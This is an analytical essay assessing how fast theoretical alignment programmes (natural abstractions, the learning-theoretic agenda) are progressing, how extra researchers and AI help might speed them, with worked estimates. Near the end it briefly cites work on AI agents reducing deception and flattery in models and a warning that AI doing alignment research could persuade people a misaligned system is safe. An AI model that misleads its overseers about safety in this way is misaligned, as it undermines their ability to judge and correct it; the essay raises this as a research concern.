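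In the 2022 update, Wentworth also revealed that he had privately expected the whole plan to take about eight years from late 2021, with roughly three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice. Even with the overlap he expected between the two stages, most of the theory should have been in place by the end of 2024. A year later, he was still looking for the next major piece of the theory.

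The 2023 version allows a similar check because it describes the result that the theory should lead to. Wentworth wanted to find out which structures in the world are natural abstractions and how trained systems represent what they learn. He hoped that these two lines of work would lead to a "grand theorem" about how structures inside a trained system come to match natural abstractions outside it. Natural latents belong to the first line of work. Two years later, Wentworth wrote that the second was much more open and that none of its tools yet addressed the core of the problem. The theorem needs both, and by his account the first is partly done and the second has hardly started.

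### The image editor

For three or four months in late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to get from theory to practice as quickly as possible by editing the natural latents inside a standard image generator. If the theory matched human concepts, a user should have been able to move one person's head, for example, without disturbing the rest of the picture. At each step they tried the easiest method, hoping it would work or at least teach them something. It did neither, and Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake".

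The failure doesn't refute the theory, because the pair had deliberately cut corners. Wentworth said the results were about as good as those he got from the small image network in 2022, but that he was aiming much higher this time. However, researchers could offer a similar explanation after almost any failed test.

Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also led to nothing notable, but fluid mechanics would make a better test. A fluid simulator based on natural latents should be more accurate than existing ones using the same compute, and anyone could check whether it was. This test is similar to ARC's requirement that its methods beat random sampling.

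Wentworth himself wrote in 2022 that theory running ahead of expectations while practice lags behind is a possible sign that the theory has lost touch with reality, although the gap was then too small to worry him much. When a reader brought this up in 2024, he answered that practice had since been about as hard as he expected. He was more worried about the opposite mistake, in which researchers learn a lot about current networks that doesn't apply to future ones.

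### How much work the 2024 estimate implies

During 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel "basically on track". This is the most useful number in the series, because it implies an amount of work. The following figures are inferences from it, not Wentworth's own. If the pace has to rise by a factor m to finish within D years, then

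work remaining, in years at the current pace = m × D.

Wentworth thought that dangerous AI was either about ten years away or only two to three. The estimate makes most sense for the ten-year case, and one of his critics also read it that way. On that reading, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years at the 2024 pace. To finish it in two to three years, the pair would have to work at 10 to 20 times that pace. A reader of the 2025 update suggested an intermediate case of about five years, which would require 6 to 8 times the 2024 pace.

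The required speedup also rises with every year that the pace stays the same. If the pair have worked at their 2024 pace since then, 28 to 38 years of the original 30 to 40 years of work would remain. They would have eight years to do it, so they would now need to work 3.5 to 4.75 times as fast.

According to the schedule in the 2022 update, only about five years of work should have been left at the end of 2024. The implied figure is six to eight times that, even though Wentworth thought the theory was ahead of expectations for at least part of the period. Some of the increase is because his earlier optimism relied on a field-wide paradigm that would speed up everybody's research, while by 2024 he assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. His estimate was also based on a feeling about being on track, not a calculation, so the implied figure could easily be wrong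 by a factor of two.

Wentworth thought the gain was possible. He estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so they needed roughly the same improvement again. He hoped to get it from regular practical tests of the theory. The 2025 update reports no such gain.

The estimate is also for the full plan, and Wentworth has never thought that everything depends on finishing it. In both 2021 and 2023 he wrote that if only 18 to 24 months remained, he would build the best solution he could with current understanding. He expects even partial progress on the theory to be more valuable than other work, partly because human understanding limits how much alignment research people can hand over to AI. A programme moving at a quarter of the speed needed to finish in time might therefore still be worth funding.

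The ten-year case itself looks less likely than it did. Wentworth leaned towards it in 2024 because he doubted that the reasoning models of the time would soon be able to improve themselves without help. He added that if he was right, another AI winter, a slump in interest and investment, was likely within a year or so. No slump came. Suppose he had given the ten-year case a 60% chance, with a 70% chance of a winter in that case and none otherwise. After two years without one, the chance of the ten-year case should fall to

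(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 31%.

The 60% and 70% are only illustrative, but any numbers that fit what he wrote would lower the chance. Self-assessments are therefore worth reading in full, because a prediction about AI can change the estimate of a programme's prospects more than anything in the assessment about theory.

### Objections to the 2025 update

One commenter on the 2025 update told Wentworth that he didn't seem to be making much progress compared with how close he had said he was. The commenter thought the theory was probably too simple to be useful, because Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory. Natural latents, for instance, treat a particular tree and the category "tree" as the same sort of thing, while an introductory semantics course would separate them. The commenter would have preferred researchers to study particular words closely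 and generalise slowly.

This person hadn't followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, so the comment is weak evidence about what came later. But the complaint about pace doesn't depend on those details, because Wentworth's own estimates also imply that the programme is far behind. The complaint about method is less convincing. Wentworth and Lorell regularly test their ideas on simple physical cases, such as a solid object that a simulation represents as connected particles, a grid of filled cells or a moving mesh. A good theory should let us identify the same object in each representation. But they choose the cases themselves, and none of them is much like "honesty" or "harm".

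Another commenter argued that concepts are too varied for a single theory, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on a great many ideas. The commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts, later said the number might be nearer 1,000, and thought most of the work still lay ahead. The critic who had cited Bacon objected to this ranking and placed Wentworth among the best philosophers of alignment, but was also unsure whether the mathematics was of much use. The replies were more about Wentworth's standing as a thinker than about how fast he was making progress.

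Wentworth had already answered the argument from variety in the 2023 version. As a student he too believed that evolved systems were too messy to understand. He changed his mind partly because of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, which shows that the networks by which genes regulate one another are full of simple, recognisable patterns. He thinks a system often looks hopelessly complex only because people have divided it into the wrong units. His answer shows that a general theory might exist, but it doesn't bring one closer. Biologists found those patterns by studying real organisms in detail, which is roughly what the Bacon critic recommended.

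Other objections concern the plan's last step, retargeting the AI's search. One commenter doubted that an AI would have the right concepts to aim at, since "love" and "humour" may be natural only for minds built like ours. Another thought retargeting wouldn't work because a mind's values are spread throughout it. If someone's brain were edited to make them spend 50 years on a desert island working on one problem in number theory, they would eventually wonder why they were doing it. An edit that stopped them from asking such questions would probably also damage the curiosity they need to solve the problem.

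A third person replied that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, and that these plans are almost as good as the ones they make for their real goals. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from any particular goal. The commenter with the island example accepted this for short periods and, after a few hours' thought, became somewhat more optimistic about longer ones. If the doubts are right, a complete theory of abstraction would still leave a large part of the plan undone, and the estimate of 30 to 40 years would be too low.

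### Why such forecasts tend to be too early

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. On average, the students took even longer than they had estimated they would if everything went as badly as possible.

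The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected. Multiplying Wentworth's private estimate of eight years by that ratio gives about thirteen years, far less than the 30 to 40 that his later estimate implies. But a thesis is a familiar kind of task that other students have completed, whereas nobody has ever finished a theory of abstraction, and a researcher who doesn't yet know the next step can't list the remaining ones. The study is therefore good evidence that such estimates are too short, but poor evidence of how much too short they are.

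Knowing about the planning fallacy doesn't remove it. Wentworth mentions it in several of the posts and tries to allow for it. For example, he thought his fallback solution would take less than 12 months to put together but planned for 18 to 24. His public odds in 2021 also allowed for bad surprises. The core theory still took longer than he had privately expected.

A common remedy is to look at how similar projects turned out. The obvious comparison in 2021 was with MIRI, whose work on the theory of agents had been slow. Wentworth expected to go faster because he thought MIRI had asked slightly wrong questions. MIRI wanted to design an AI with provable properties, while he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets. He could test his ideas on all of them. He may be right, but people whose projects ran late usually also had reasons to think theirs would be different.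 An estimator could start from the record of earlier programmes and then give such reasons some weight.

### What an outsider can learn from a self-assessment

Some of Wentworth's statements are easy to score, such as the one about efficient algorithms, which had a date and a result that other people could have seen. "Theory is ahead of expectations" has neither, and to score it readers would need to know what he expected. He didn't publish his eight-year estimate until 2022, in the same post in which he judged that he was on schedule or slightly ahead. Outsiders couldn't check that judgement at the time, but once the estimate was public, they could compare his later progress with it.

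Research can also go better than expected and still be far from finished. In 2024 Wentworth wrote that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person, but in the same passage he said they needed to work three to four times as fast. Suppose a researcher expects to do 2% of the work in four years and does 4%. That is twice the expected pace, but at that pace the other 96% will take 96 years. The same caution applies to Kosoy's favourable verdict on the LTA's progress.

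An outsider would learn more from such a series if each year's post included estimates of the chance of finishing by a stated date, the years of work left at the current pace, and the speed-up needed. Wentworth has given each of these at least roughly, but never all in one year.

Selection makes researchers' estimates of their own programme too optimistic, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose many people look into a programme with a 10% chance of success, and their estimates vary widely around that figure. If only those who estimate above 30% join, the staff's average estimate will be above 30%. Those who later lose hope tend to leave, which keeps the average high. An outsider should therefore lower the staff's estimates more than anyone else's, even though the staff know the programme best.

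Selection has less effect on changes in one person's view. Wentworth's optimism in 2021 partly explains why he was working on the programme, so it is weak evidence about the programme itself. His loss of confidence by 2024 is better evidence, because he had reason to hope the work was going well and had seen more of it than anyone else. But this evidence is also incomplete, since a researcher who gives up altogether will probably stop writing yearly updates.

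An estimator can correct for some of this by asking people who studied a programme but didn't join it, such as Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism. Soares took a similar look at natural abstractions in 2023 and found the technical ideas underwhelming, but this was before Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents.

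## Judging whether more researchers would shorten the work

Wentworth and Lorell think they would have to work three to four times as fast to be on track, and in 2023 Kosoy hoped to speed up the LTA by recruiting. Hiring speeds up only some tasks. Ten people can check ten cases at once, but they can't prove theorems about a concept that nobody has defined yet. An estimator therefore has to separate the work that more people could share from the work that would take just as long with more people.

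### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the difference in 2022 with invented numbers. Suppose aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into independent pieces of five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. Four people could work on the chains at once, but hiring more people would not finish any chain in less than 25 years.

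If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the field has a year to spare. Suppose a line of research would complete all 900 years of parallel work but also bring dangerous AI two years closer. The deadline would then be 24 years away and the chains would still need 25, so the field would fail with 99.6% of the work done. Soares was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps alignment even more.

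The model also shows when hiring helps. If nobody sits idle, N researchers need roughly

1,000 ÷ N years or 25 years, whichever is longer.

Two people would need 500 years to finish the work, 20 would need 50, and 40 would need 25. Adding more than 40 people would not shorten it further. A team of two could therefore still finish sooner by hiring, even though the work contains a long chain of sequential steps.

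The next table varies one number at a time, starting from Soares's own case in the first row. The last two columns apply if the field has enough people.

| Longest chain | Parallel work | Deadline | People needed for the minimum time | Without the trade | With the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 900 person-years | 26 years | 40 | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
| 25 years | 1,800 person-years | 26 years | 76 | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
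| 10 years | 900 person-years | 26 years | 94 | 16 years to spare | 14 years to spare |
| 25 years | 900 person-years | 40 years | 40 | 15 years to spare | 13 years to spare |
| 25 years | 900 person-years | 15 years | 40 | 10 years late | 12 years late |

Doubling the parallel work only changes how many people the field needs. The outcome depends on whether the longest chain finishes before the deadline, so the trade turns success into failure only if the deadline is between 25 and 27 years away. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 50 years, the trade lowers the chance of success by 2 ÷ 50, or four percentage points.

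In an understaffed field, the same trade could even be worth making. Suppose the deadline is 40 years away and 20 researchers would need 50 years to finish. The trade would bring the deadline forward to 38 years but leave only the chains, which the researchers would finish in 25.

Soares thought 25 years was fast for this kind of work, and his median estimate put dangerous AI less than "decades" away. His view was therefore closest to the last row, where even unlimited hiring can't get the work done in time and only a later deadline would help. This fits MIRI's later call for a halt.

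### Finding the longest chain

Soares gave two reasons to expect long chains in theoretical work. First, one person sometimes has to withdraw for years to rebuild the basic concepts, as he thinks happened with Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry. Second, fields often form around ideas that are slightly wrong, and those ideas are replaced only after a new generation learns the technical machinery while still young enough to see the problem differently. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join. But observing how current models behave is easy to divide among many people.

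One reader pointed out that all these examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering goes much faster in wartime. Another replied that many engineers can help once somebody has worked out what to build, but that nobody has yet done this for alignment. If so, some of the parallel work also has to wait for the serial work, and the minimum time is longer than in the toy model. But Soares's examples show only that some theories took a long time, so we can't use them to estimate how long the chains in a particular programme are.

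To estimate whether more researchers would shorten the work, one can list the remaining tasks and note which others must be finished before each can start. Suppose a programme has three research directions that will take four, six and nine years, and then needs seven years to merge the results. One person would need 26 years. Three people working in parallel would need 16, and a fourth would help only if the nine-year direction or the merging could be split.

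Parts of the LTA are sequential. For one proposed language for hypotheses, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests proving regret bounds first with any algorithm and then with efficient ones. Researchers also can't finish merging the agenda's directions into a unified theory until they have finished the directions themselves.

The past is a less reliable guide. Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, the bandit result followed in 2024, and the more general theory came in 2025. With so few researchers, some of the delay was probably because nobody had time for the next step, so the work that had to be done in sequence could have taken much less than five years.

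*Open Problems Create Paradigms* offers a useful test of whether a task is ready to hand over: anyone who understands the problem should be able to recognise a solution. A conjectured regret bound passes this test, but Wentworth's search for the next "foothold" doesn't, because most of the work is finding out what the problem is.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many people won't finish the work in a quarter of the time. The field's history gives this some support, since Kosoy, Wentworth and the founders of Timaeus each started a new programme instead of speeding up an old one. People talented enough to advance a theory are often the ones who notice its flaws, and they may prefer to pursue their own ideas. Matolcsi also advised newcomers to try their own ideas first.

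In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy replies that this is "not at all the case" for the LTA, which has "shovel-ready" problems that people can attack in parallel. The article lists more than a dozen numbered research directions, most of them with several parts. Some connect to established subjects. One proposal, for agents that reason about their own computations, builds on methods for working out the rules of an unknown automaton (a simple abstract machine) by asking questions about it. A specialist in those methods could start there without mastering the rest of the LTA.

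Soares and Kosoy could both be right. Researchers who each have their own programme may not help one another much, while a programme with a list of clear problems can still use more people. But Kosoy's reply is stronger for the listed problems than for merging research directions, which will require people who understand several of them.

People who don't stack can also help by making separate attempts. Suppose an attempt takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success. Twenty independent attempts have a

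1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

chance that at least one succeeds. None of them will finish in less than ten years, so this is no use if the deadline is in five. But if successful attempts take anywhere from 10 to 30 years, having more of them also brings the likely date forward, because the field only has to wait for the fastest.

The attempts have to be different, though. Suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true. A single attempt still has a 5% chance, but twenty now have only a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. In 2022, Soares wanted a larger network of people to work on agent foundations, although he was too pessimistic about the field to want everyone working on it.

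### The ALTER prize

If Kosoy is right, newcomers should be able to solve problems that somebody else posed, and other researchers should then use their results. In September 2022, ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit with Kosoy on its board, tried this by offering $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the LTA by October 2023. An entry needed a new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties. The main purpose was to find people to hire, preferably ones who could work with little guidance, so ALTER promised no mentoring. It received one entry, which the organisers judged not good enough.

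Contests on less specialised alignment problems did better, though they didn't require entrants to prove a difficult theorem. AI Alignment Awards drew 118 submissions on two topics, including how to build an AI that lets people correct it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, and eight of those people won money.

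The more likely explanation is that few interested people could do the work alone, since hardly anyone fully understood infra-Bayesianism at the end of 2023. Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the reason, because ALTER had a list at that time of well over 100 people who had expressed interest in mathematical alignment. The prize is therefore good evidence that strangers couldn't pick up these problems unaided, but weak evidence about what they could do with training.

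### Hiring and mentoring for the LTA

Kosoy's recruitment plan has produced little growth. A US project that ALTER supported hired Gergely Szucs in late 2023 to work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and later hired Appel, who had already worked with Kosoy for years. Szucs wrote about using the theory to interpret quantum physics. In mid-2024, ALTER (2024) described the project's directions as promising but reported "no additional concrete outputs". By the end of the year, it saw "substantive progress". Kosoy's unsuccessful application to expand the two-person team listed among the main risks failing to find a suitable person and hiring someone without enough skill. So nobody has found out what a larger permanent team would achieve.

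Kosoy, who leads the research programme, has also supervised newcomers through MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. One of them worked on string machines, a framework someone else had devised for describing complicated machines as combinations of simple parts. The framework had no general way to limit how long such a machine runs until the scholar's paper, *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, supplied one. Kosoy then linked to this line of work in the list of research directions as an "initial foray".

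Another scholar wrote *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which describes how agents in a repeated game might learn to reach outcomes where none can do better without another doing worse. The idea came from a draft of Kosoy's, which the scholar expanded and made easier to follow. That saved Kosoy time, but it doesn't show that newcomers can supply the ideas. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesian haggling* wrote that the approach might be key to understanding several interacting agents, but that "the jury is still very much out".

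Established collaborators have done more. In a 2023 list, Kosoy asked for an infra-Bayesian version of a known measure of how hard a problem is to learn. According to a later note, the programme "did even better" by creating decision-estimation theory, and Appel is first author of the resulting paper, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. In a smaller example, Kosoy thanks Felix Harder in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for solving a related technical question. So researchers on the LTA can add to each other's progress, at least when they know the theory well.

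The largest group of newcomers came through SPAR, another mentoring programme. Fourteen mentees and their mentor, Paul Rapoport, used published work by Kosoy, Appel and Gelb to build the first working prototype of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype.

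In one experiment, an agent chooses between two options, and in some worlds the option that usually gives the higher reward also carries a small risk of a huge loss. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case without assigning a probability to being in one of these risky worlds. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe rate of 4%. An ordinary Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure it was safe had a rate of 65%, while one that started with the right probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that started with the right probability.

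This shows that people outside Kosoy's group can learn enough of the theory to use it, without taking up Kosoy's time. But the prototype only handles very simple problems and doesn't remove any of the main obstacles on Kosoy's list. Even the risky option isn't a trap in Kosoy's sense, since the agent can carry on after a huge loss. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear, so the bounds don't guarantee that the agent's average loss per round will shrink. They published in May 2026, so it is too early to judge how much others will use the work.

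### A shared problem in natural abstractions

Research on natural abstractions has a better example of one group solving another's problem. A natural latent must be recoverable from either of two parts of the world alone. A weaker, "stochastic" version only requires that someone who knows one part learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stricter one does too, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof, worked on the problem for most of four months and then published their own proof. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they expected the result to be foundational for basically all their later work on natural latents.

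In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, two outsiders, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of study. They had started the project to get some practice with the proofs. Lorell (2025) credited them with the correction in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* and proved a replacement for the broken step, using a different measure of error. Harwood and Gillen then tried and failed to prove the conjecture themselves, but their numerical searches suggested that it was true with a constant of about 1.8.

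In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* announced a computer-checked proof with a constant of 1,771, written with a lot of help from AI. Other people soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one of them extended the result from two parts of the world to any number of parts. Someone else had already independently written a formal statement of the conjecture, which helped confirm that the computer had checked the right theorem.

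So outsiders can help a small programme considerably, and finding the flaw may have saved Wentworth and Lorell from relying on an invalid proof for another year. But this problem was unusually easy to share because anyone could check a proposed answer. One of the people who improved the result also doubted that it mattered much for natural abstractions as a whole. More researchers may solve the well-posed problems sooner without bringing the programme any closer to the next result it can build on.

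### Putting a number on extra staff

An estimator could treat training as a cost. Suppose the LTA grew from two researchers to eight. If each newcomer did half as much as Kosoy or Appel and took up a tenth of one expert's time, the team would do the work of

2 − 0.6 + 3 = 4.4 experts,

or 2.2 times as much as before, although it would have four times the staff. If each newcomer did only a tenth as much as an expert, the training would cancel out the whole gain. The record doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. The factor also applies only to work that people can share, so an estimator should leave the longest chain at its full length.

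## Allowing for AI help with theory

AI, like extra staff, can speed up a programme. Most of the record, including the LTA's theorems up to 2025 and Wentworth's estimate of how far behind he was, dates from when AI could do little original mathematics. That changed during 2026, so an estimator can't assume the old pace will continue over the next few years.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. As late as August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it made progress on a related problem. Scientific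 American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, but Claude helped to prove it three months later.

AI hasn't sped up all theoretical work by the same amount. A theorist has to choose a question, form definitions, prove theorems, check the proofs and judge whether the results matter for the larger goal. To adjust the past rate of progress for AI help, an estimator needs to know how much of a programme's time each task takes and how much AI speeds it up.

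### Proving theorems

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts the six months before its proof. In May, OpenAI's models resolved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and in September they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

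Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose which approaches to explore, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments and had far surpassed him by the end.

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI published a result on matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that is central to modern AI. The textbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n grids. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI had shown in October that algorithms can bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 2.25. The November paper gives a proof that no exact algorithm can go below 2.25, and a computer has checked part of that proof. For very large grids, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best, compared with 8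 for the textbook method. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove the exponent is above 2, because such a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

The LTA needs results of both kinds. Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't always match, and they don't know whether an efficient algorithm could do as well as their inefficient one. These questions are about as precise as the one about matrices, and far fewer people have worked on them. Answering them may be well within reach of current AI.

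AI also seems to do especially well where people have already worked out an approach. In October an OpenAI model proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists use every day. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He expects the other half, which has no such approach to build on, to take much longer. Forecasts like this have done badly in 2026, but the distinction between problems with and without an established approach is still useful for comparing research programmes.

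Within the three programmes, the clearest documented case of AI help is the proof about natural latents that Lorell announced in August. AI can also save time by showing that a conjecture is probably false. If ARC's researchers could have asked a model about their stronger conjecture on the first day, they might have saved most of the person-year they spent on it.

### Checking proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Writing long proofs this way used to be so slow that few people did it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project in 2024 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and mathematicians expected it to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.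 Even if the human project had taken only two years, the agents would have been 66 times as fast.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which others. The only mathematical guidance from humans was an occasional instruction, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

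Anthropic repeated the exercise in November with a team of 1,000 agents, which took 28.7 hours. The team had a head start, with the definitions, 59 intermediate results to aim for and 47 lemmas from the first project, according to the Russian article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). But it had no special platform, so one agent led the others and built its own system for sharing out the work. One of the agents had put the chance of finishing the hardest part at below 1%. The leader assigned about 750 agents to that part, and they proved it by splitting it into 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep. Some work that looks serial in a human project may therefore be divisible among a large enough team of agents.

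Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, has done the same for a much longer text, the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages. Its agents worked within a loose hierarchy and found many of their own tasks, including ones they could do in parallel. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, describes the main difficulty as keeping thousands of connected definitions and theorems consistent.

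Alignment theory could gain a great deal from computer-checked proofs. A routine check would have exposed the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's original proof without outsiders having to find it. So few people understand infra-Bayesianism that it is hard to find a competent human referee, but Lean can check its proofs without one. But Lean can't check whether a definition of "agent" describes the systems people are worried about.

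### Forming definitions and choosing questions

Famous mathematical problems already have settled definitions. Alpöge didn't have to decide what the Riemann hypothesis should be, and mathematicians can recognise a proof of it. In the LTA and natural abstractions, much of the work is finding a definition that makes a vague worry precise, and no theorem can confirm that the definition is right.

AI may still be able to invent concepts while working toward a fixed target. Tao said in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant subjects. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with.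 His first impression of the November proof was that it used something completely different. If others confirm this, it will be the best evidence so far that AI can form useful new concepts.

The most careful measurement of how well AI chooses its next step comes from machine learning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

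The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the models did far better on some tasks than on others. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

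These results apply more directly to SLT, which relies on experiments, than to the LTA. Even for SLT they cover only part of the research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied a score to aim for. Theorists usually have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

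Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions for new ideas, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people. Forty hours of computing time may be too little for either to invent much.

### Judging whether a result matters

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good safety research proposal from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who were strongly confident. Another researcher would score the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model,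 Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. Skill at other work doesn't seem to carry over, because Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but performed near chance here.

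All the proposals were for experiments, so the test is only indirect evidence about theory. It also treats the experts' opinion as the right answer. That would be a bigger problem in alignment theory. Kosoy, Wentworth and Soares disagree about which questions matter, so a model couldn't agree with all of them.

Results are very different for work with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods and data that would reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents could see each attempt's score on public safety tests and had to preserve the model's general ability. They found methods that worked for all ten problems. According to Anthropic, these methods also held up on safety tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times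 larger.

For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. This favours the agents, because it compares the best ideas they reached after repeated testing with the average human idea. But repeated testing is cheap for AI. In an earlier study, Anthropic spent about $18,000 running nine agents for a total of 800 hours on a different alignment problem. They recovered 97% of the performance that a model loses when it learns without correct labels.

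If AI is good at raising a score but poor at judging whether the score means anything, it could produce a lot of convincing but irrelevant work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a related warning about experimental research, arguing that AIs doing the research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. In theoretical work, computer checking catches false proofs but not correct theorems that are irrelevant to alignment.

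People can also miss what matters in AI-produced work. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contains, as an intermediate step, a lower bound on the size of certain circuits, a problem researchers had been stuck on since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't presented the bound as a separate discovery. Two outside specialists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. Few specialists could do this for a long AI-written paper on infra-Bayesianism.

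### Calculating the speed-up

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest as it was. Work that used to take one year now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

The shares and factors in this example are only illustrative.

| Kind of work | Share of time before AI | Factor | Time left, as a share of the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | 10% | 1 | 10% |
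| Forming definitions | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Proving | 45% | 50 | 0.9% |
| Checking | 15% | 50 | 0.3% |
| Judging relevance | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Whole programme | 100% | 2.4 | 41.2% |

Here 60% of the work goes 50 times faster, but the whole programme goes only about 2.4 times faster. If AI did the proving and checking 500 times faster instead of 50, the overall factor would rise only to 2.5, while doubling the speed of forming definitions would raise it from 2.4 to 3.2. Tests like TASTE are therefore more useful for judging whether theory is about to accelerate than AI proving another famous theorem.

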